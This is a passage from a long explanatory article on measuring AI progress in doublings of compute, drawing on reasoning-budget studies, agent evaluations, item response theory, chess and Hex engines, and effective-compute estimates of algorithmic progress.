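When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. One panel varied the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. The other varied test-time compute, which the model uses while answering. In both panels, the points lay close to a straight line when compute was plotted on a logarithmic axis.

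OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covered almost exactly a hundredfold range, or about 6.6 doublings. He took the straight line to be the middle of a larger S-shaped curve, like the ones Jones found for Hex players given more search. Ord also found a straight line when he plotted the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics problems against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.

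### Where longer reasoning stops helping

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B, at reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, a range wide enough to show the gain per doubling changing. If a model was about to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and at the limit they made it answer. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy, with the gain in percentage points per doubling in brackets.

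| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B on AIME | s1-32B on AIME | R1-32B on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% (4.8) | 33.2% (4.2) | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% (8.7) | 41.8% (8.6) | 48.2% (6.8) |
| 8,000 | 53.8% (7.3) | 47.1% (5.3) | 54.8% (6.6) |
| 16,000 | 54.9% (1.1) | 45.8% (−1.3) | 53.1% (−1.7) |

On the science questions, the score rose by nearly 7 points per doubling up to 8,000 tokens, then fell at the next doubling as the models began to abandon correct answers. If the experiment had stopped at 8,000 tokens, the gain per doubling would have looked steady. On AIME, the gains first grew and then shrank, much as they did for Althoefer's random-game players.

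The exact figures should be treated with caution. Zhou and colleagues describe a single deterministic answer to each of 60 AIME problems, so every accuracy should be a whole number of sixtieths, but the reported 37.8% is not. Their counts of changed answers also cannot fit the accuracies. From 1,000 tokens upwards, they list 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 111 correct answers on only 60 problems. The general shape of the results is easier to trust than any single step, because other studies found it too.

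The point at which extra reasoning stops helping depends on the problem's difficulty. On a mathematics benchmark with five difficulty levels, Zhou and colleagues found that R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 7,500 on the hardest. That is a difference of nearly three doublings for one model in one subject.

Prucs and colleagues saw the same dependence across 19 open models and five benchmarks, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate science. They let each model reason until it stopped on its own and estimated the number of operations it used. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute up to a "knee", beyond which more computation improved accuracy little. The knee came below 10^16 operations per question on the two easier benchmarks and at much higher compute on the harder ones.

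Most of the points on that line come from different models, which differ in size and training as well as in how long they reason, so its slope is not strictly a gain per doubling. The slope also can't show what would happen if one model reasoned for longer. Nearly all the models spent more computation on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, probably because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

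Prucs and colleagues also rank models by an efficiency score, which divides average accuracy by the logarithm of the operations used. This treats log compute as if it had a natural zero. Suppose one model scores 64% with 10^16 operations and another scores 42% with 10^14. Dividing by 16 and 14 gives efficiencies of 4 and 3, so the first model ranks higher. If we count the same work in trillions of operations, the logarithms are 4 and 2, the efficiencies are 16 and 21, and the second model ranks higher. The ranking can change because changing the unit of compute adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves differences in log compute the same but alters any score divided by it.

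Looped models show a plateau with a simple mathematical form. They spend more computation by passing their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing any reasoning. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped models with 140 million and 370 million parameters and tested them with up to 24 loops. They measured loss, the error in predicting the next token of ordinary text, and found that it closely followed

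L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT)

where T is the number of loops, L∞ is the loss that remains however long the model runs, and Z and z are positive constants. Each extra loop removes the same fraction of the loss that more looping can still remove. Doubling the number of loops therefore squares the fraction left. If half remains after two loops, a quarter remains after four, about 6% after eight and less than half a percent after sixteen. The gain per doubling soon collapses, much faster than the gradual decline in chess.

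In one 140-million-parameter version, loss fell from 3.28 with one loop to 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Only the middle third of the layers repeats, so four loops take about twice the computation of one, and eight take about 3.3 times as much. Doubling the computation reduced the loss by 0.31, and two thirds more computation after that reduced it by another 0.02.

Prairie and colleagues found that gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training. A model trained with more loops could therefore use more at test time, so here training sets the number of useful doublings. These models are very small, however, and the result may not carry over to large ones that reason in words.

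### Agents with budgets of millions of tokens

Agents now use budgets thousands of times larger than those in the Zhou study, and on some tasks their scores are still rising at the largest budgets tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI and the security company Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Older models levelled off sooner. AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so it could have missed a modest decline in the gains.

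AISI also built two simulated computer networks for agents to attack, one of which requires 32 steps. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose linearly with log compute for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or 3.3 doublings, improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

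The widest comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI. They tested 12 models, the latest from April 2026, on seven benchmarks, but ran only two of the models on all seven. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

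The extra tokens helped on some benchmarks but not on others. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, scores kept improving well past the roughly 1 million tokens that published tests typically allow. The same happened on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions with a typical budget of only 64,000 tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the budget ran to 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, suggests that the results differ because extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

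On two software benchmarks, AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, or roughly 7% per doubling. Part of any such gain can come from the rules of the test. McFadyen and colleagues ran one version of their experiment in which the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct, could submit up to 999 times, and stopped at its first success. Under these rules, a larger budget could not lower the score, and the model gained information from the grader as well as more computation. They also ran a version without this feedback, and found that feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems.

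Newer language models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones did. In rebel13.nl's test of chess engines, by contrast, the old engine Fruit gained about four times as many points from its last doubling as Stockfish 14 did. Stockfish was close to the limit of what its games could measure, while the newest language models still had many unsolved tasks. In both cases, the gain from a doubling depends on the system and on how much room the test leaves for improvement.

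To find out why scores rise so smoothly, AISI also compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. The number of tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a person twice as long took an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks.

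A steady gain per doubling depends partly on the benchmark's mix of task lengths. Suppose a test has ten tasks that take a person one hour, ten that take two hours, ten that take four and ten that take eight. If an agent needs twice as many tokens for a task twice as long, and succeeds whenever it has enough, each doubling of its budget adds ten tasks to its score until it has completed them all. If the test instead had 34 one-hour tasks and two of each other length, the same agent would complete 34 tasks once it had enough tokens for a one-hour task, and each further doubling would add only two.

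Estimating a time horizon avoids some of this dependence. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance of success on its hacking tasks, AISI estimated a horizon for the best models of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The budget grew by 4.3 doublings and the horizon by 2.8, so the horizon grew by an average of about 0.65 doublings per doubling of tokens. For one model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, the average was 0.60. We can't tell from only two budgets whether the gain was steady between them.

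Extra compute may affect scores on software tasks differently from scores on hacking tasks. AISI noted that results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, suggest that scores on some software engineering tasks stop rising at very large budgets. Fogelson and colleagues likewise describe sharply diminishing returns to test-time compute on METR's time horizon measure.

Evaluators commonly give a model enough tokens for its score to plateau, then report that score. METR (2026) points out that the plateau score is not well defined if the score never levels off. One alternative is to fix a target score and report the fewest tokens a model needs to reach it. This comes close to measuring capability in doublings, because a model that needs an eighth of the tokens another model needs is three doublings ahead at that score. However, the method gives no finite number for a model whose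 plateau lies below the target.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found diminishing returns and plateaus across public benchmarks in every half-year of model releases he examined. But he measured gains per additional token, which would shrink even if the gain per doubling were constant, so only the plateaus are evidence against a constant gain. For example, a score that rises 5 points with each doubling gains 5 points per thousand tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and 2.5 per thousand between 2,000 and 4,000. Newer models plateaued at larger token budgets on most benchmarks, but the rate of gain showed no consistent trend over time.

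He also compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. He suggested that some benchmarks are easy enough for the smaller model to score well on, and found that the larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder ones. The relative gain from doubling tokens therefore depends on the benchmark, even for two models released together.

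### The dispute over logarithmic axes

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord argued that charts like OpenAI's make weak returns look like healthy progress. These charts plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, whereas most readers are used to logarithmic vertical axes, which compress rapid growth into a straight line. If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, going from 30% to 80% takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much compute.

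Ord called exponentially rising compute use the characteristic signature of brute force. He compared o1 with a study in which other researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a logarithmic axis, the success rate in that study also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but a straight line alone couldn't show that he was right.

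His other example was the performance of o3, o1's successor, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88%, far above o1, but used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1's cheapest version. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, so the chart could not show how much of the gain came from a better model.

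On such a chart, shifting the curve to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor. Ord considered this a modest achievement and thought a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be more substantial progress. His example of a steeper slope was alpha-beta search in games, which doubles the depth reached with a given number of doublings. The distinction also matters for using doublings as a unit, because the new model's lead over the old one, measured in doublings, is the same at every score after a shift to the left but varies with the score after a change of slope.

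Costs have since fallen faster than Ord expected. He assumed they would fall fourfold each year, making o3's result 1,000 times cheaper in five years. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a composite index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, a rate that would give a thousandfold reduction in less than two years. His estimates vary widely with the score chosen and the method of averaging. Falling prices also don't change the shape of any one model's curve.

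Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gave a more direct reply. People also charge more for longer jobs, so a model that spends twice as much on a task twice as long is no less efficient. Redwood Research proposed measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. On this view, an AI system's costs at first grow in step with task length, until further gains become much more expensive. Better models can handle longer tasks before reaching that point. The post clarified the question but did not settle it, because it illustrated the argument with invented data.

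AISI's time horizons provide a rough check for hacking tasks. When the token budget grew by a factor of 20, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the task length grew by a factor of 7, so the budget per hour of human work grew by a factor of about 3. Of the 4.3 doublings in the budget, about 2.8 went with longer tasks, as Redwood Research would expect. The other 1.5 raised the budget per hour of human work, which is the kind of increase that worries Ord.

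*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggested there may be threshold effects. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, ten doublings of cost might be well worth paying for, even if they added few percentage points. Ord is concerned with whether the trend can last. He repeated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that the gains are steady but come from exponentially growing inputs, which can't keep growing forever.

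### Treating questions as opponents

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising by the same number of points with each doubling of computation. R1-32B gained 7.3 points on AIME between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at that rate it would pass 100% within seven more doublings. A decline in the gain per doubling may therefore come from the percentage scale rather than from any weakening of the model's improvement.

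Item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests, offers a score without this limit. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and both are numbers on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the ability, D is the difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the question separates weak test-takers from strong ones. If *a* is the same for every question, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. The model "wins" if it answers correctly, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. With *a* equal to 1, one unit of ability is worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a further version with a guessing parameter, for tests where even a random answer is sometimes right.

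As in games, the odds of a correct answer can keep growing after the percentage correct has almost stopped rising. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by about 10, so the two steps add nearly equal amounts of ability. Questions also have two advantages over the opponents in the game experiments: they can't produce draws, and they don't share the model's blind spots, as a copy of the model does in self-play. However, if 2% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to stop improving at 98%.

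Ho, Denain and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), treating each whole benchmark as one opponent. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but overlapping results link them all, just as a chain of games can link chess players who have never met. For example, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 2.65.

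Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying every ability and difficulty by a positive constant, if the values of *a* are divided by the same constant. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by using the WinoGrande benchmark as the reference. Their scores therefore form an interval scale, like Elo ratings.

But unlike Elo, this scale has a slope, *a*, that differs between benchmarks. A gap of one unit multiplies the odds by e^a, so the same gap in ability gives a larger advantage on some benchmarks than on others. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

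Fogelson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that underlying ability is linear in log compute. The work compares different models by training compute, so it doesn't measure how much one model gains from thinking for longer. The linear result is also less surprising given how Ho and colleagues chose their formula. They used an S-shaped one partly because earlier research had found that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. If that curve is the formula's logistic curve plotted against log compute, ability must be linear in log compute. The more informative finding is that a single ability value per model predicts scores on many tests well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation on average.

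Ho and colleagues found that the ability scores also rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which was measured separately and explained 85% of the variation. A one-unit increase in ability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long.

METR's method is a form of item response theory. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time people take to complete it. Ability is then the logarithm of the time horizon, and its natural unit is a doubling of task length. Because difficulty is based on human working times rather than model scores, the unit has a meaning outside the test. On this scale, AISI's hacking results amount to an average gain of about 0.65 units per doubling of test-time compute between its two budgets.

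### Ratings against human programmers

Competitive programming comes closest to the experiments in chess and Go, because it produces ratings against human opponents. The contest website Codeforces rates its users with a version of the Elo formula. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests and estimated ratings for several models.

| System | Codeforces rating |
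|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extended reasoning | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full test-time strategy | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

Only the three o1-ioi results hold the model fixed. The full strategy generated many candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. It raised the rating by 407 points, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favor of the model with the strategy over the same model without it. For a programming olympiad, OpenAI generated 10,000 candidates for each part of a problem. If it did the same for Codeforces, starting from one candidate, the number of candidates doubled about 13 times and the rating rose by an average of 31 points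 per doubling. That average is within the range of Stockfish 14's gains per doubling in the rebel13.nl test, but the number of candidates is an assumption, and an average can't show whether each doubling added the same number of points.

More than two thirds of the 407 points came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Running those tests takes far less compute than writing the programs, so the gain depends heavily on being able to recognise bad answers with little compute.

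The two effects are easier to separate in OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model generated about 10,000 candidate programs per problem. Submitting 50 of them at random would have scored 156 points on average. Submitting 50 chosen with the full strategy scored 213, and submitting all 10,000 scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model used about the same amount of computation each time, and its score more than doubled because more of its correct programs were submitted.

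The later o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions. OpenAI chose them from about 1,000 candidates per problem by taking those that had used the most computation. Longer reasoning was evidently a useful sign of quality among attempts at the same problem, although Prucs and colleagues found that, across problems, wrong answers tend to take longer.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) kept a limit on submissions and increased the computation instead. Its method, GenCluster, also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. The score rose consistently with compute, and gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. However, contest points have a maximum and depend on how the organisers divide them among the problems. Neither study reports Codeforces ratings for one model at successive doublings of compute, which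 could be compared much more directly with the chess and Go results.

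## Trading training against search, and software against hardware

Most of the experiments so far varied one input and held the rest fixed, but developers usually change several at once. They might train a player for longer and let it search more, or buy faster machines and write better software. If doublings are a common unit, doubling one input should have the same effect as a fixed number of doublings of another, whether the system is weak or strong.

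Some doublings are interchangeable almost by definition. For example, a chess program given twice the time searches the same positions as a copy on a chip twice as fast. But training and search are different kinds of work, and better software isn't an amount of computation, so their exchange rates need testing.

### Testing whether two inputs add

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when such exchanges are consistent enough to allow addition. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, covers two inputs that together produce a result we can rank but perhaps not measure. Applied to training and search, the aim is to find numbers for each input that satisfy

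performance = F(f(training) + g(search))

where f and g are the scales for the two inputs and F is any increasing function. A monotone rescaling of performance changes only F, so it makes no difference whether we record Elo, its exponential or a bare ranking. Felten and Liedes could have gone on disagreeing about chess ratings and still agreed on the outcome of this test.

The central condition is double cancellation. These made-up scores satisfy it:

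| | Short search | Medium search | Long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium training | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Large training | 40 | 50 | 55 |

Small training with medium search and medium training with short search both score 20, so going from small to medium training is worth the same as going from short to medium search. Medium training with long search and large training with medium search both score 50, so going from medium to large training is worth the same as going from medium to long search. If the steps add, going from small to large training should be worth the same as going from short to long search. The scores agree with this, since large training with short search and small training with long search both score 40.

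The next table differs in one score.

| | Short search | Medium search | Long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium training | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Large training | 45 | 50 | 55 |

More training and more search still always help, and the two smaller steps still match. But large training with short search now scores 45, while small training with long search scores 40. No values assigned to the amounts of training and search can be added to reproduce this table. Squaring the scores or replacing them with ranks wouldn't help, because the test depends only on which scores are higher, lower or equal.

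Suppose small training with medium search does at least as well as medium training with short search, and medium training with long search does at least as well as large training with medium search. Then small training with long search must do at least as well as large training with short search, and the same must hold for any three levels of each input. Luce and Tukey also required that a change in one input can always be matched by a change in the other. When all their conditions hold, f and g are interval scales that share a unit.

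To see when that unit is a doubling, plot log training compute against log test-time compute and draw a line through all the combinations that perform equally well. If the lines for different levels of performance are straight and parallel, each has the equation

a × log2(training) + b × log2(search) = constant

Performance then depends only on the sum on the left, so logarithms are additive scales for both inputs. They are the only such scales, apart from changes of unit and zero. A doubling of training replaces a/b doublings of search for every player, so an additive scale must give every doubling of training the same value. If the lines bend or fan out, doublings are not equal steps, though another pair of scales might still be additive. If double cancellation fails, no pair of scales can be additive.

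None of this requires a constant gain per doubling. The rating could climb steeply and then flatten as the sum grows without changing the exchange rate between the inputs.

### Training and search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search using the Elo ratings of trained Hex programs that searched from 1 to 512 positions per move on a 9×9 board. For each of several ratings, he found the smallest combinations of training and search that reached it. The trade-off was linear in log compute. With ten times more training, a program needed about fifteen times less search to reach the same rating, down to a minimum of one position.

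A doubling of training was therefore worth about 1.18 doublings of search. The nine doublings of search from 1 to 512 positions were worth about 7.7 doublings of training, or a factor of 200. Doublings of training and search are unequal but convert at a fixed rate.

The exchange rate between training and search supports doublings as a unit better than most of the rating curves do. It stayed roughly constant even though the gain per doubling of search varied widely, and it would not change under any monotone rescaling of the ratings.

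Training can replace search only until the player looks at a single position. Further training can still raise its rating, but there is no search left to replace. The lines also join the combinations that use the least compute, and moving along one can mean switching to a different network. If one small network stops improving at some rating, no amount of search will make up for the training it lacks.

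Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. The rate at which one replaces the other doesn't settle which a developer should use more of, since training is done once and search is repeated at every move.

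### Old engines on new computers

We can measure better software by the hardware it replaces, since software has no obvious quantity to double. If a new chess engine needs a quarter of the old engine's computing power to play equally well, the new software is worth two doublings of computing power. We can add these to doublings from hardware only if the new engine saves the same fraction of computing power on every machine.

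Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a direct test to separate the gains from adapting software to bigger computers from the gains due to better software and the bigger computers themselves. In one match, an old engine would run on the hardware of its time, to find how little computing power a new engine needed to equal it. In the other, the new engine would run on modern hardware, to find how much computing power the old engine needed to equal it.

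If doublings were additive, both matches would give the same ratio. Christiano gave the example of a new engine that needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The new software would then be worth 6.6 doublings on the old machine and 13.3 on the new one. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. In the discussion that followed, he asked for ratings of both engines over a range of positions per move. In a plot of rating against positions per move, the horizontal distance between the two curves, measured in doublings, is the value of the software. If doublings are additive, that distance should be the same at every rating.

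After testing a modern engine on old hardware, Hippke (2021) tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6.0, a commercial engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish. Without a single draw, he could not estimate the gap in strength. Ratings from older hardware suggested that Rebel would draw only about one game in 2,200. At that rate, collecting ten draws would have taken about 15 days of computing, and he had no good computer available.

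He then played two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, against each other. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to equal the new one, so eight years of software work equaled five doublings of compute. The results were consistent across the speeds he tried, which is some evidence for a constant exchange rate. But he tried only games of 30 seconds or less, and his assumption that longer games would give the same answer is untested.

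A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over the same period, which is three doublings. If doublings add, software supplied five of the eight doublings in total, or 62%. Hippke instead used Elo ratings. The old version gained 189 points when given eight times the compute, and he compared this with published gaps of 379 and 631 points between the versions. He concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of progress in chess. But a gap between two versions on equal hardware comes from software alone, so it can't be used as the total when calculating hardware's share.

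The published gaps also fit poorly with Hippke's matches. The first three doublings gained 63 points each, so the last two would have had to gain 95 each to close a gap of 379 points, or 221 each to close one of 631. Chess engines usually gain less from later doublings, so the true gap at the speeds he used was probably smaller than either figure.

Converting Elo into doublings at a fixed rate causes a similar problem. In the discussion of Christiano's question, Hippke estimated that Stockfish gained about 700 points over eight years on constant hardware. He put the usual gain per doubling of compute at 70 points, which makes the software improvement equivalent to ten doublings. But he also said that the gain per doubling falls from about 300 points with very little compute to about 30 after some ten doublings. The same 700 points would equal 23 doublings at the lower rate and just over two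 at the higher. The only safe way to express the improvement in doublings is to slow one engine down or speed the other up until they play equally well.

Other remarks in the discussion of Christiano's question suggest that the exchange rate does change when one kind of engine replaces another. Hippke found that Leela, which relies on a neural network, gained slightly more from extra compute than traditional engines did, and performed worse than they did with very little compute. Replacing a traditional engine with Leela would therefore be worth more doublings on a fast machine than on a slow one, and on a slow enough machine it might make play weaker.

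Go is a more extreme case. One contributor wrote that KataGo could hold a 5-dan rank on an online server using one processor core and a single playout per move, while older engines could not reach that rank even on large clusters. If so, no amount of hardware that anyone has tried makes up for the difference in software. However, part of KataGo's strength comes from the computing used to train its network, which far exceeds what it uses to play. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, knowledge gained through training when the old engine's makers could not have afforded the computing required.

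### Ratings from history

Historical records cover far more programs than anyone could rerun. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson of MIT (not Ken Thompson, who built Belle), Ge and Manso compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially, and that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field.

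Their chess and Go slopes include gains from better software as well as faster hardware, so they don't measure gains per doubling in the sense used here. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 60 rating points, while programmers add another 20 points a year through better software. Ratings then rise by 100 points per doubling. A chart of ratings against log compute shows a straight line, and computing power seems to explain all the progress, although 40% of it came from programmers.

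Comparing programs from the same year would help if they ran on very different hardware, but strong programs have usually run on good machines. Christiano's third effect would remain even with perfect records. If a new method works well only on fast computers, there is no correct way to divide its gain between the method and the computers.

### Effective compute

Researchers who forecast the progress of language models often combine hardware and software into one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how. A better algorithm shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left. The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain, and

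effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a developer trains with eight times the compute and an algorithm four times as efficient, effective compute rises 32-fold, which is three doublings from compute plus two from the algorithm. Fogelson and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they ask whether developers with small budgets can catch up. They multiply the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, algorithms and investment to get the growth of effective compute at the frontier. For developers whose budgets stay fixed, they leave out investment.

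Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the practice widely known in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, each equal to about 3.3 doublings. He estimated that larger training runs and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude per year. For the four years after GPT-4, he forecast three to six orders of magnitude in total, with a best guess of about five, or nearly 17 doublings. He treated some other improvements, such as giving models tools and time to reason, as additional gains and did not fully convert them into compute.

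The sum is valid only if the curve shifts by the same factor at every level of capability. This is the same parallel-lines condition as before, with the choice of algorithm as one of the inputs.

### Algorithms worth more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that condition in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 14.4 doublings. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss.

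The most important comparison was between LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The largest models compared had fewer than 30 million parameters. The loss figures below exclude the part that Gundlach and colleagues estimated no model could remove.

| Where the comparison applies | Efficiency gain over the LSTM | Doublings |
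|---|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 | 7.9× | 3.0 |
| Loss of 2.5 | 29× | 4.9 |
| Typical compute in 2017, extrapolated | 77× | 6.3 |
| Typical compute in 2023, extrapolated, early Transformer recipe | 352× | 8.5 |

The Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. But later refinements to the Transformer seemed to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale tested. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, published in 2022, also brought gains that grew with scale.

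Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, or 11.7 doublings. At around 10^16 operations, the gain might be only about 20 times, or 4.3 doublings. The same decade of research was therefore worth nearly three times as many doublings to a large developer as to a very small one. These totals depend on extrapolating across a factor of about a million in compute, and they are sensitive to the slopes fitted to the small models. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows within the measured range is more secure.

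No scale can make both a growing gain and a fixed gain additive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early Transformer with 10 doublings of compute equals an LSTM with 14, and that its advantage grows by half a doubling with each further doubling. Suppose also that a refined Transformer always needs exactly one doubling less than the early one. If the gains added, the refined Transformer with 10 doublings would equal an LSTM with 15. But it equals the early Transformer with 11 doublings, which equals an LSTM with 15.5. This violates double cancellation, so replacing log compute with another scale would not make the gains additive.

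Improvements can also overlap at a single scale. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes and multiplied them, they got a 21.7-fold gain, or 4.4 doublings. A model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, or 3.0 doublings. A forecaster who added up the separately measured improvements would overcount by almost one and a half doublings.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is better suited to checking for such overlaps. Patel and Han combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years and scored the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Those are savings of 3.6 and 1.9 doublings, or 5.5 in total if the gains don't interact. Testing double cancellation requires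 a grid like this, which pairs old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, but the scores are noisy enough to hide a moderate failure.

Even the speed of progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models, each trained with more compute than the last, that share a modern design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each token. Compared with LSTMs, algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the advantage stays at a factor of two, so the growth is zero. The design never changes, but using LSTMs as the reference still adds to the number of doublings attributed to software each year.

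The choice matters for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems improved their own algorithms while the supply of computers stayed fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms with only 2025's compute, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 times that compute.

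The total improvement is 3.3 doublings, of which hardware supplied 1.6 and software apparently 1.7. Measured on the old hardware, however, software supplied only 1.3, which together with hardware's 1.6 makes 2.9. The missing 0.4 is the extra value that the new algorithms gained from the larger training run. Davidson thinks this error is small in practice, because companies probably compare new algorithms with quite recent ones every few months, before compute has grown much. If so, adding doublings can be a reasonable approximation over short periods, even where it fails badly over a decade.

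### Reading effective compute from loss

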